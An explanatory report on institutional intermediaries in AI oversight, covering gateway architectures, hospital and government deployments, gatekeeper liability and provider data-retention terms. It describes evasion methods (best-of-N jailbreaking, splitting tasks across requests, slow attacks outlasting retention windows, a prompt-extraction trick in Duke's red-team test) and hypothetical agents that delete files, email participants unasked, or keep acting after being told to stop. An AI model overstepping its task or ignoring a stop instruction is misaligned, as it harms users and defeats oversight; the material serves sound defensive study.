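# Institutional intermediaries in AI oversight: universities, hospitals and governments between AI providers and users

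## Who stands between AI providers and users

Many people reach large AI models through an employer, a university or a government department rather than their own account. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and sets its usage policy, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *abuse monitoring*, the provider screens requests and responses for breaches of that policy, mostly with software and sometimes with human readers. An *institutional intermediary* ("the institution" for short) is an organisation that gives its own members access to a provider's model. There is often also a *cloud reseller*, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which sells access to a provider's model on its own platform. For example, a hospital doctor's question to an assistant may go from the hospital's software to Microsoft's cloud, where a model that OpenAI trained answers it.

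An AI provider can compare traffic from all its customers but may not know who typed a given prompt, while a university knows that the sender is a second-year chemistry student but may have no record of the prompt itself. How much each knows depends mostly on how the institution buys and delivers access.

### Four ways to supply access

The simplest way for an institution to provide AI is to buy seats in a provider's own product. Staff sign in to a service such as ChatGPT, the institution pays and sets rules for its use, and the provider runs everything else. The Department of the Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) concerns a service of this kind. The US health department, HHS, planned to offer ChatGPT in all its operating divisions, and its rules forbid staff to enter personal data, health information, procurement-sensitive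 material and several other categories of information. Because the institution runs no software of its own between the employee and the model, it depends largely on staff obeying such rules and on the provider's controls.

An institution can instead run a *gateway*, software that receives users' requests, checks who sent them and forwards them to a model under the institution's credentials. The requests go through the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets programs use a model, rather than through a chat page. On Carnegie Mellon's *AI Gateway*, faculty and staff set up teams, each with named owners, members and an account to charge, and receive a key tied to their university ID. Stanford also issues each key to a named requester, but according to its *AI API Gateway FAQs*, the requester may give the key to anyone they think should have it. A Stanford key therefore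 identifies the payer more reliably than the user.

Buying models through a cloud reseller is a separate choice, and many institutions combine it with a gateway. The University of Birmingham's gateway sits on top of Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosting models. The university's *Build It and They Will… Build It?* explains that users apply for a package of models with its own rate limit, someone approves the application, and the gateway keeps no memory of earlier requests. The pilot has about 30 active users so far. Boston Children's Hospital built a chat assistant on OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft does not retain the conversations, while the hospital stores them in an encrypted database. The hospital may well hold the only copy once a conversation is over.

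Finally, an institution can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own machines. University Hospital Bonn did this on a single server with eight graphics processors and now offers the service to more than 10,000 employees. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks outside connections and shuts itself down if one becomes possible. Hospitals can also run very large models this way. According to *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), Hokkaido University Hospital runs a model in the trillion-parameter class on a single host inside its closed network.

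No provider monitors the traffic at Bonn, because none of it leaves the building. The hospital has also limited its own monitoring. Its data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days, and its works council, which represents staff, consented only if the hospital collected no usage statistics to monitor employees. The alarms that Nowak and colleagues describe concern data leaks, not staff misusing the model.

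### One request through a gateway

Carnegie Mellon and Stanford both use LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. The path below traces one prompt sent by a researcher. It follows LiteLLM's *Life of a Request* and adds the sign-in and the provider's side.

1. **Sign-in.** On a chat page, the researcher logs in with a university account. A script carries a key that the gateway issued earlier.
2. **Permission and budget.** The gateway looks up the key, first in fast memory and then in its database, and checks that it is valid and has money left. It then checks the rate of requests against limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server.
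3. **Optional filter.** The institution can switch on content filters and the masking of personal data. For hospitals, *IT Infrastructure and Security* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends scanning each prompt for patient identifiers at this point, before it leaves the network.
4. **Forwarding.** The gateway picks a copy of the model, translates the request into the provider's format and sends it under the institution's key. If the call fails, the gateway tries another copy, and after that a different model if the institution has named one as a fallback.
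5. **The provider's checks.** The provider or cloud reseller applies its own filters and abuse monitoring. Unless the institution attaches a code for each user, the whole university looks like one customer.
6. **Answer.** The response comes back through the gateway to the researcher.
7. **Log entry.** Only now does LiteLLM record the cost and send out its logs, as background tasks.

The order matters for oversight. Because the log entry comes last, an institution that only keeps logs can investigate a harmful request but cannot stop it. The checks in step 2 can stop a request, but they concern money and volume. A valid key with budget left gets through whatever the prompt asks for, unless the institution has turned on a filter. (A spending cap does at least limit how much harm one person can do in a month, which is worth something.)

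A gateway can also keep the only record that combines all of a person's requests. Researchers often switch between models from several companies, and each company receives only the requests sent to its own models.

This holds only for requests that pass through the gateway. The hospital guide names two common ways data bypasses it. Staff paste patient data into consumer chatbots, and note-taking tools inside the patient-record system connect to the record vendor's infrastructure.

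### The Fontys pilot

The most detailed public account of a university gateway comes from Fontys ICT, the computing school of a Dutch university of applied sciences. Huijts and Suilen (2025) report on a six-month pilot with 300 users in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*.

Fontys built its gateway to address unequal access and privacy concerns, not to monitor safety. Students who could afford subscriptions had better tools than those who could not. Others chose API providers for their free allowances, with little regard to where their data went. In December 2024, SURF, the Dutch research and education network, advised against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the only assistant Fontys had licensed, on privacy grounds. SURF lowered its risk rating to medium in September 2025, but by then the school had concluded that it needed its own way of deciding which tools to trust. It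 considered three alternatives to a gateway. Subscriptions for all staff would have cost more and tied the school to one vendor. Joint purchasing through SURF would have lowered prices but not resolved the privacy problems. Running everything in-house would have taken too much hardware and staff time.

The platform has three layers:

- The front end is a chat page with the university's sign-in. It shows where each model runs and roughly what it costs. Before using a US-hosted model for the first time, a user must tick a box for each listed risk.
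- The gateway, a product called Portkey that the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt AI Connect* also uses, issues keys with spending limits and ties every call to a user or group. It records usage without recording content.
- The provider layer is the catalogue of models. Fontys bought some through Microsoft's European data centres, connected directly to Anthropic for others, and ran a few on its own hardware, so one small pilot combined a gateway, a reseller and self-hosting.

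Huijts and Suilen report that the service ran reliably, was widely adopted and had no privacy incidents. Costs stayed low. The chat page never reached its cap of $500 a month, and $10 was enough for nearly everyone with direct API access. Staff reviewed each application for API access by hand, usually within two working days, and rejected some. Applicants had to describe their project and show that they had first tried models on their own computers. Students also needed a supervisor's backing. This review is a modest form of oversight that a provider selling to the public would struggle to copy. However, the criteria were educational and financial, and nobody screened for dangerous projects.

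The pilot provides almost no evidence about misuse. Huijts and Suilen report no test of whether the platform could detect it, and staff could not have used the gateway's records to check a suspicious prompt because the records held no content. Spending dashboards might have shown an unusual spike. Fontys left it to Anthropic to review the content of Claude requests for abuse, and could not verify how that review works. By Fontys's description, Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days and flagged ones for longer. Changes in providers' terms were monitored informally, with no one assigned to the task, and a permanent service would still need a procedure for handling incidents. The finding of "no privacy incidents" is therefore weak evidence about misuse, since a platform that does not look for misuse would produce the same result whether or not it occurred.

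### A hospital assistant and a government platform

Duke University's health system has an assistant, Scout, that answers clinicians' questions about a single patient's record and cites the source of each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks over 11 months. Each task creates a log entry linking one user, one patient record and one response. Users agree to terms stating that Duke logs their use for safety monitoring, among other purposes.

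Before opening Scout to all its physicians, Duke had its information security office attack it. Testers failed to pull data from one patient's record into another's, and a Microsoft security product raised alerts when they attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to talk a model out of its rules). But they found that an odd character-substitution trick revealed more of Scout's hidden instructions than intended, and that nobody could independently verify the audit logs. Duke then began sending prompts and responses to a separate index for logs that contain patient data. The study is weak evidence that the monitoring works in practice, because it set out to measure adoption and because jailbreaks are easier to catch in a planned test than in real use. However, the log helps the hospital check whether a doctor had any reason to ask about a particular patient, which only the hospital, and not the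 provider, can judge.

In the US government, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and manages services for other federal agencies, acts as an additional intermediary. It runs USAi, a shared platform that offers models from five companies through the clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A request can therefore involve an employee, an agency, GSA, a cloud reseller and the company that made the model. *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA) USAi* (2026) describes the arrangement of one customer, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as an agreement to test and evaluate the models. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports that GSA is converting the platform from a free service to a paid one while handling purchasing and testing for the agencies.

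Adding an intermediary between AI providers and users has not produced a uniform check. USAi's chat page has built-in guardrails, but USAi's *API Documentation* makes agencies that build their own applications "fully responsible for security and safety". The filters also vary by model. For OpenAI and xAI models, Microsoft's standard filter screens for hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and attempts to hijack the model. For Google, Anthropic and Meta models, GSA adds nothing to the protections that the model companies supply.

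It is also unclear who can read the prompts and responses. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, administrators at each agency can see that agency's logs for a limited time, and the model vendors have no access to prompts or responses. But in the privacy assessment of its own use of the platform, GSA (2026) lists "AI service providers" among those that receive prompts and responses for processing. These are most likely the cloud companies that host the models. If so, the companies that made the models cannot monitor this traffic for abuse, which leaves the monitoring to the reseller, GSA or the agency.

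### Who sees what

The table gives the usual position in each mode. Contract terms can change it, and so can codes that mark each user's requests without naming the user.

| Access mode | Who can see content | Who knows the user's identity | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats in a provider's product | The provider; the institution, as far as its administrator tools allow | The provider and the institution | Either one |
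| Gateway to a provider's interface | The provider; the institution, if it logs content | The institution; the provider sees only the institution's key | The institution; the provider can usually block only the whole key |
| Models through a cloud reseller | The reseller; the institution, if it logs content; the provider only if the contract allows it | The institution; the reseller sees only the customer's account | The institution; the reseller can usually suspend only the whole account |
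| Open-weight model on own machines | The institution | The institution | The institution |

When an institution buys seats from a provider, the provider already has both the text and the account behind it, so monitoring by the institution may largely repeat the provider's work. With a gateway or a reseller, the company running the checks has the text but can't identify the user, while the institution can identify the user but sometimes, as at Fontys, doesn't have the text. When the institution runs the model on its own machines, it is the only party that could notice anything. Institutions are in a position to monitor use, but doing so takes money and staff time and reduces users' privacy somewhat. When does an institution add safety that the provider's own checks lack?

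## Deciding which risks an institution can oversee

Legal scholars have long asked when the law should make one party responsible for stopping another's wrongdoing. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. An accountant, for example, can refuse to approve a client's false accounts. An institution that issues keys to an AI model could also act as a gatekeeper, since it can revoke them.

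### When to enlist a third party

Kraakman set four conditions for making someone a gatekeeper, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies to the internet:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty would deter the wrongdoers.
- Potential gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could turn.
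- Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burdens on innocent people, such as friction between a gatekeeper and its honest clients. He distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence them over time. A provider that blocks an account is a bouncer, while a university supervisor is much closer to a chaperone.

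*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes how such a third party fits into a system of rules. In its regulator–intermediary–target model, a regulator, which may be a private body, makes rules to change the behaviour of a target, and an intermediary helps to interpret, monitor or enforce them. For an AI usage policy, the provider is the regulator, the institution is the intermediary and the student or doctor is the target. Intermediaries can contribute operational capacity (including access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy. Institutions have plenty of access, and students will probably accept discipline from their university more readily than from a distant company. But institutions lack independence, since a university that investigates a professor may be investigating someone who brings in large grants. The paper uses "capture"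 for cases where the target comes to dominate the intermediary.

Two recent proposals apply these ideas to AI, though neither concerns institutions that buy access for their members. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers, which supply computing power for AI, should secure infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. It compares this to airlines checking identities and denying boarding. The proposal focuses on frontier AI and leaves out ready-made model services. It also relies on billing and hardware data, from which a compute provider can probably recognise a large training run without reading any content. A gateway lacks such a signal, because a dangerous question to a chatbot may cost no more than a homework question. To find dangerous questions, an institution generally needs people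 or software to read the text.

In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) studies the auditors, start-ups and accredited certifiers that check whether companies comply with AI laws. She rejects strict liability, under which a gatekeeper pays for a failure even if it took reasonable care. Concepts such as "fairness" have no settled definition, and new firms have little reputation to lose. Langenbucher expects gatekeepers facing lawsuits they could not reasonably defend to monitor too much. Universities and hospitals have reputations to lose, but "suspicious prompt" is about as vague as "fairness", so her warning probably applies to them too.

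### Testing institutions against Kraakman's conditions

Employers can already dismiss staff, universities can expel students, and hospitals can report doctors to licensing bodies. These penalties should deter much ordinary misuse, such as a nurse looking up a neighbour's record, if people expect someone to notice. They do much less to deter an outsider with a stolen key or someone who plans mass harm and does not care about keeping a job. The case for gatekeeping is therefore strongest for rare and severe misuse, which most institutions have little practice in recognising.

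An institution's incentive to prevent harm depends on who would be harmed. A hospital has strong reasons to protect its patients and their data, a government agency has strong reasons to protect its secrets, and universities care about their reputations. All of them have weaker reasons to prevent harm to strangers. At Fontys, for instance, nobody screened applications for dangerous projects. Providers can create an incentive by contract. According to its developer guidance on GPT-5, OpenAI warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it stops the whole organisation's access to the model. One student's requests could therefore cut off thousands of people from a tool they use every day, which gives the university a reason to find that student first.

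Institutions do worst on reliability. A student whose university key stops working can open a personal account or download an open-weight model. A government agency can block outside services on its own computers, but its employees can still use them on their phones, as can hospital staff. An institution can reliably stop misconduct only when the wrongdoer needs something it controls, such as patient records, internal systems or a less restricted model. A hospital's checks on its own assistant may prevent snooping in records, but they would barely slow down someone looking for advice on explosives.

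The work needed for detection also varies. Duke's hospital assistant already creates a log entry linking each user to a patient record, so checking for snooping should take fairly little extra work. Fontys would have had to start almost from scratch, because it had no incident procedure and its gateway recorded no content. Government agencies often have security staff, but USAi divides responsibility among GSA, the agencies and the cloud companies, which makes it harder to decide whom a legal rule should bind. Reviewing alerts takes staff time at every institution. Detection can also harm innocent users, for example if a student studying extremism decides it is safer not to ask about it.

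A general duty on institutions to police their members' AI use therefore looks hard to justify on Kraakman's conditions. It looks much easier to justify a narrower duty to oversee the institution's own records, systems and credentials, and any special access it has obtained for its members.

### What each side knows

An institution knows more about its users than an AI provider does. It knows whether a user is a virologist, a trainee nurse or a procurement officer, what work that person is supposed to do, and who supervises them. Its staff can ask the user about a strange prompt in person and respond with discipline, training or help, whereas a provider can usually only refuse, warn or block.

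Unlike a single customer, a provider can compare accounts across customers and notice when the same technique appears in several of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A provider can also train detectors on a model's internal activity as the model produces an answer, which customers of a closed model cannot do because they receive only the answer.

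Both advantages have limits. A university does not know what every doctoral student is working on, and a provider sees only part of an operation that uses several companies' models. Even so, the difference in what they know is large enough to suggest which of them should take the lead on a given risk.

### Five cases

If an outsider steals a student's gateway key, the institution is better placed than the provider to respond. The thief's requests look to the provider like the university's usual traffic, but the university can see that they come from an unfamiliar network at four in the morning, call the student and cancel only that key. The provider may still notice first if the thief's prompts match a campaign it knows from other customers. The institution's advantage also shrinks if people are allowed to pass their keys to others, as they are at Stanford, because an unfamiliar user may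 then be legitimate.

For biological or cyber misuse, the provider should lead on detection. Few universities employ anyone who could recognise a dangerous step in an ordinary-looking protocol, and fewer could do it across thousands of conversations a day. But the institution can often resolve a doubtful case. The Florida radio station WDBO reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application that involved gain-of-function research, which can mean making a virus more harmful. A university's grants office or biosafety committee could probably find out quickly whether such an application was real and the work approved. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic did not publicly name the researchers or institutions it blocked, so a university reading the report could not tell whether it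 concerned one of its own laboratories unless Anthropic had told it privately.

The institution's knowledge is of seriously limited help against a malicious insider. Such a person in a virology laboratory has a real job, a real project and a supervisor who will confirm both, so the context that clears an innocent researcher would clear them too. An institution's assurance should therefore lower the provider's suspicion but not remove it, and the provider should still refuse the most dangerous requests.

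Hospitals should lead in overseeing clinical errors. Suppose an assistant leaves an allergy out of its summary, and a doctor then prescribes the wrong drug. The provider's abuse monitoring would probably find nothing to flag, because nobody has broken a usage policy. The provider may have seen only part of the record and does not know what happened to the patient. The hospital has the full record, knows the outcome and employs clinicians who can judge whether the summary was wrong. But it may mistake a general fault for a local accident. If a new version of the model misreads units of measurement everywhere, the provider needs reports from several hospitals to notice.

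A student who writes to a university chatbot about suicide needs a good answer immediately. The model can answer at any hour, and the provider is responsible for the quality of its answer. With a gateway, though, the provider doesn't know who or where the student is. The university may know both, and it has counsellors, but an alert sent at midnight is of little use if nobody reads it until Monday. Students may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think their tutors read the conversations. The university can help without monitoring anyone by putting its own counselling and emergency numbers on the chat page. Whether its staff should also follow up on alerts depends on whether they can respond quickly and keep the alerts from disciplinary staff.

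The last case is an agent, an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or sending email. A researcher asks it to clean a dataset, and it also deletes the original files and emails the study's participants. The institution should lead, because it knows the assigned task and controls the accounts through which the agent acts. It could have prevented the damage without anyone reading a conversation by giving the agent a copy of the data and no access to email. The gateway's log alone may not show what happened, since the deletion is recorded on the file server and the messages in the mail system. The provider can see the model's proposed actions and notice if agents overstep in the same way at many customers, and it is the party that can correct the model.

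### Vouching for researchers

Safeguards against dangerous biology often block legitimate research because the two can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Anthropic therefore launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked. This hinders real biologists, who need a way to prove their identity. Institutions can help by *vouching* for researchers, which means confirming their identity and purpose and promising to supervise the access that the provider grants.

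OpenAI has built several programmes on this idea, including the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and what it intends to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. The models still refuse to help with weapons, the usage policies still apply, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse.

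A related programme covers biology work with OpenAI's mainline models. The form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, sets out what an organisation must attest:

- It has misconduct policies and ways to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel.
- It controls insider risk, for example through regular access reviews, separation of privileged duties and background checks where appropriate.
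- It has named a person who handles insider threats and proactively monitors use of the programme.
- It will notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse, compromise or breach of terms.

The organisation may use the programme only for the work described in its approved application. It must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the approved credentials in breach of the terms, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

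As of November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to its specialist biology models: a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work and a Research tier for frontier biology, which requires additional review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, so the safety of the riskier work depends more on vetting and on the institution's own supervision. Laboratories at US universities can apply through their lead researcher, but one laboratory's approval doesn't extend to others just because they share a university email address. In *Request access*, the form for the models' research preview, OpenAI also asks institutions to designate a person accountable for safety, limit access to people with a defined need, and remove that access promptly afterwards. The applicant must pass a government ID check.

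Anthropic also uses affiliation, though affiliation does not always give researchers access to a less restricted model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* invites organisations to register for the company's verification programmes for dual-use cybersecurity and life-science work. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution can verify their position and add their researchers to a team plan. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives researchers free credits for its standard models, but they are not exempt from its usage policy, and the company acts when an organisation's rate of violations passes a threshold.

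Vouching largely answers the objection that wrongdoers can go elsewhere, at least while no freely available model is equally capable. A researcher who loses special access cannot recover it by opening a personal account. The institution also risks its standing with the provider if one of its laboratories is careless. It is less clear how well vouching works in practice. OpenAI's forms and help pages give no figures on misuse by approved users. The attestations describe an institution's controls, and OpenAI can ask for supporting documents, but a university could have every listed control and still fail to notice a dangerous project, or be the source of the danger itself.

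### The cost of looking

An institution that monitors its members pays for software and staff, while most of the benefit may go to people outside it. Monitoring may also expose it to liability. If a student seriously harms someone, a university that didn't monitor students can say it didn't know of the danger, but the victims' lawyers will ask a university that received an alert why nobody opened it.

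Two American cases from the early internet show how oversight can increase an institution's legal responsibility. Zittrain describes how a court in 1991 treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor, like a bookshop, and cleared it over an allegedly defamatory newsletter that it had no reason to know about. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy, a rival that screened its message boards, as a publisher with more responsibility for what its users posted. Screening left Prodigy in the worse legal position, and the court acknowledged that the company might choose to become more passive. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute in 1996. Both cases concerned defamation on public message boards, so they don't establish how the law would treat a university's AI logs, but a cautious university lawyer could easily reason that monitoring those logs would increase the university's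 liability.

Contracts with providers can have a similar effect. OpenAI's biology terms require institutions to monitor proactively for misuse and report each suspected case within a day. An institution that monitors more closely will find more cases to report, and may lose access as a result. It therefore has a reason to do the minimum that it can call proactive monitoring, and OpenAI would have difficulty telling this from a more thorough effort.

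The best reply is that existing duties of care already create much of this liability. A hospital must treat its patients competently whether or not it reads its assistant's logs. Ignorance is also a weaker defence than it appears. Zittrain explains that even the lenient standard for distributors covers what they had reason to know as well as what they knew. A university that has received a warning email from its provider will struggle to argue that it had no reason to investigate.

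This reply is convincing for hospitals and their patients, and fairly convincing for employers whose staff misuse the employer's own data or systems. It is weaker for a university whose adult student harms a stranger with information from a chatbot, because the university's duty is much less certain and monitoring could plausibly increase its liability.

Lawmakers could respond by requiring institutions to monitor. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) notes that courts and legislatures shielded online platforms partly because they assumed that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors voluntarily, and argues that automated monitoring weakens the economic case for that shield. The argument applies only partly to universities and hospitals, which have far smaller budgets than the large platforms and owe their members more confidentiality. Strict liability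 would also invite the excessive monitoring that Langenbucher predicts. A negligence standard seems more sensible. An institution would be liable for ignoring a credible warning or neglecting the supervision it promised in return for special access, but not merely because it had monitored. Providers could support this standard by agreeing in their contracts that a prompt, good-faith report does not count against the institution's access.

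## Choosing data retention and monitoring terms with the provider

An institution can investigate a warning only if someone still has the conversation that triggered it. The institution's contract with the provider or cloud reseller largely determines who keeps the conversation, whose staff may read it, and what the institution must do for itself. A provider can keep data for safety without training on it. OpenAI, for example, stores text that customers send through its API for a limited time by default, but does not train on it unless the customer opts in.

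### From 30-day logs to customer-held records

OpenAI's terms cover the whole range of options, and an institution that negotiates nothing gets the default. OpenAI then keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may hold prompts, responses and the results of *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible cyberattack". Human reviewers, including some who don't work for OpenAI, may read some of this. According to OpenAI's list of sub-processors (outside companies that handle data on its behalf), flagged content can go to such a company's platform, which keeps samples only during the review.

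Under *modified abuse monitoring*, OpenAI leaves customer content out of these logs, except for image and file inputs in rare cases. The customer can still use features that store text for other reasons. For example, OpenAI's Responses interface, which developers use to build assistants, keeps response data for at least 30 days by default.

*Zero data retention* (ZDR) treats the logs in the same way and also overrides that storage setting, so that OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after answering. There are exceptions:

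- OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material on arrival. It keeps any image that its classifier flags, for manual review, because US law obliges it to report such material.
- Some features need storage to work. Saved conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs and fine-tuning can all leave data with OpenAI even when the organisation has switched ZDR on.
- To save computation, OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate results on its graphics processors for up to 24 hours.
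- If the model calls an outside company's tool, that company's retention terms apply to whatever it receives.

A university could therefore switch on zero data retention (ZDR), build a tutoring service on the saved-conversations feature, and still leave its students' conversations stored with OpenAI until someone deletes them.

Both controls need OpenAI's approval. An institution that uses either one becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. OpenAI's data terms don't specify how to do this. Clear rules and some training might be enough, at least until something goes wrong. But the provider no longer keeps its copy of the evidence, so if the institution's own gateway records no content either, as at Fontys, nobody can later establish what a user asked.

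Institutions outside the United States may have little choice over these terms. To store data outside the US, an OpenAI customer must get approval for one of the retention controls and sign a contract amendment. In Europe, two further arrangements described below also qualify. OpenAI offers both storage and processing in Europe, but only storage in Britain, Canada, Australia and several other countries. Account and usage data may still leave the region, and models released since 5 March 2026 cost 10% more with this option. A British hospital that wants its data stored in Britain must therefore accept more responsibility for its users, even if it has no one to supervise them.

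The newest arrangement is *customer-held records*. The institution stores prompts and responses in its own cloud account, and the provider's software checks them there for signs of misuse. OpenAI's version is Private Safety Processing (PSP), and Anthropic's is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS).

| Arrangement | What remains, and where | Who can read it | What the institution takes on |
|---|---|---|---|
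| Default logs | Prompts, responses and classifier results, with the provider, usually for up to 30 days | The provider's reviewers | Following the usage policy |
| Modified abuse monitoring | No text in the abuse logs, with rare exceptions; some features still store text with the provider | The provider's reviewers, for the exceptions | Responsibility for users' compliance; moderation and reporting that the law requires |
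| ZDR | No text with the provider, apart from the listed exceptions | The provider's reviewers, for flagged images | The same |
| Customer-held records | Prompts and responses in the institution's cloud storage; limited alert data with the provider | The institution's staff | The same under OpenAI's terms, plus storage, keys and the review of alerts |

Under all four arrangements, the provider's automated filters check each request as it arrives, so obviously dangerous requests are still refused if an institution chooses zero data retention (ZDR). But under ZDR the provider can't go back and review past requests.

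OpenAI lets a customer choose modified monitoring or zero data retention separately for each project. A university hospital could use zero data retention for an assistant that reads patient records and keep default logs for a general chat service. This is probably better than one rule for everyone.

### Buying through Microsoft

An institution that buys OpenAI's models from Microsoft comes under Microsoft's abuse monitoring instead of OpenAI's. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, as of November 2024 the company stored prompts and responses for up to 30 days and let authorised employees read content that its systems had flagged. Approved customers could turn off this storage and human review, an option that Microsoft, like OpenAI, called modified abuse monitoring. As with OpenAI's version, other features could still store data. With batch processing,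 stored data stayed in the customer's chosen geography, but Microsoft might process it in any geography that hosted the model. Boston Children's Hospital has an arrangement of this general kind.

Anthropic applies its retention requirement for its most capable models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as well as its own, so an institution cannot avoid the requirement by buying through a reseller. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the retained data stays in Amazon's environment for Bedrock customers and in Google's for Agent Platform customers. On Microsoft's Foundry, a customer with zero data retention has to create a separate subscription to use these models. An institution with one central cloud account therefore has to decide which departments get the stronger models and which keep the stricter privacy terms.

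### Why providers want to look back

ZDR works well with filters that judge one request at a time but poorly with *cross-session detection*, which compares many requests over time or across accounts to find misuse that no single request shows.

Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops 199 out of 200 such attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attack is hard to spot from single requests, because each failure is just another refusal and a success may look harmless. Anyone who can compare the requests will find 200 nearly identical prompts from one account, which is hard to explain innocently.

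Attackers can also split a task across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes OpenAI's example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. Anthropic mentions espionage and data extortion campaigns, which may run for weeks.

Stolen credentials matter most to universities and hospitals. A thief's individual requests may look ordinary, and the theft shows only as a change in the account's usual behaviour, so someone needs a record of that behaviour. Agents raise a similar problem even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A filter with no record of that instruction might not flag the later actions.

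The logic here is strong. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour across time unless it retains some information from earlier activity. It is less clear how much extra misuse this retention helps catch. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over several months, but neither company, in announcing its system, said how many cases it had found that single-request filters would have missed. Attackers can also evade a 30-day window by working more slowly.

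### How the terms changed in 2026

Anthropic began the year's changes on 9 June, when it introduced a 30-day data retention rule for its "Covered Models". Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are a substantial step up in capability and create elevated risk if misused. The first were Claude Fable 5, which was available to any customer, and Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to approved partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cyber and biological topics.

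The rule affected only organisations that had ZDR. Anthropic already kept other customers' data, so a university on standard terms had nothing to change. A hospital with ZDR could still use older Claude models under its existing agreement, but it had to accept retention for any use of the new ones.

By default, no Anthropic employee could read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

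These limits didn't satisfy many regulated customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would breach privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. This probably overstates the legal obstacle. The GDPR restricts storage but does not forbid it, and some of OpenAI's terms allow hospitals that have signed its healthcare agreement to process patient data that OpenAI retains. Retention is still a problem for an organisation that has promised its patients or clients that no outside company will keep their data.

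OpenAI responded to the same unease on 19 August by previewing PSP. It presented the system as a way to keep offering ZDR, and said that some recent frontier models had required customers to let their provider retain sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) made the comparison with Anthropic explicit. OpenAI clearly had a commercial interest in the contrast, but it agreed with Anthropic on the main technical point, saying that its own safety systems need some context over time.

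Anthropic changed its data retention policy on 1 September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company introduced EFS after business customers raised concerns about how it would store and review their information. More than 100 customers, including large US banks, helped shape the system. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models.

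The default retention period for Covered Models is still at least 30 days, and Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on 9 November. EFS gives some customers a different place to keep the data, so it is not quite right to call it the end of the retention requirement, as some coverage did.

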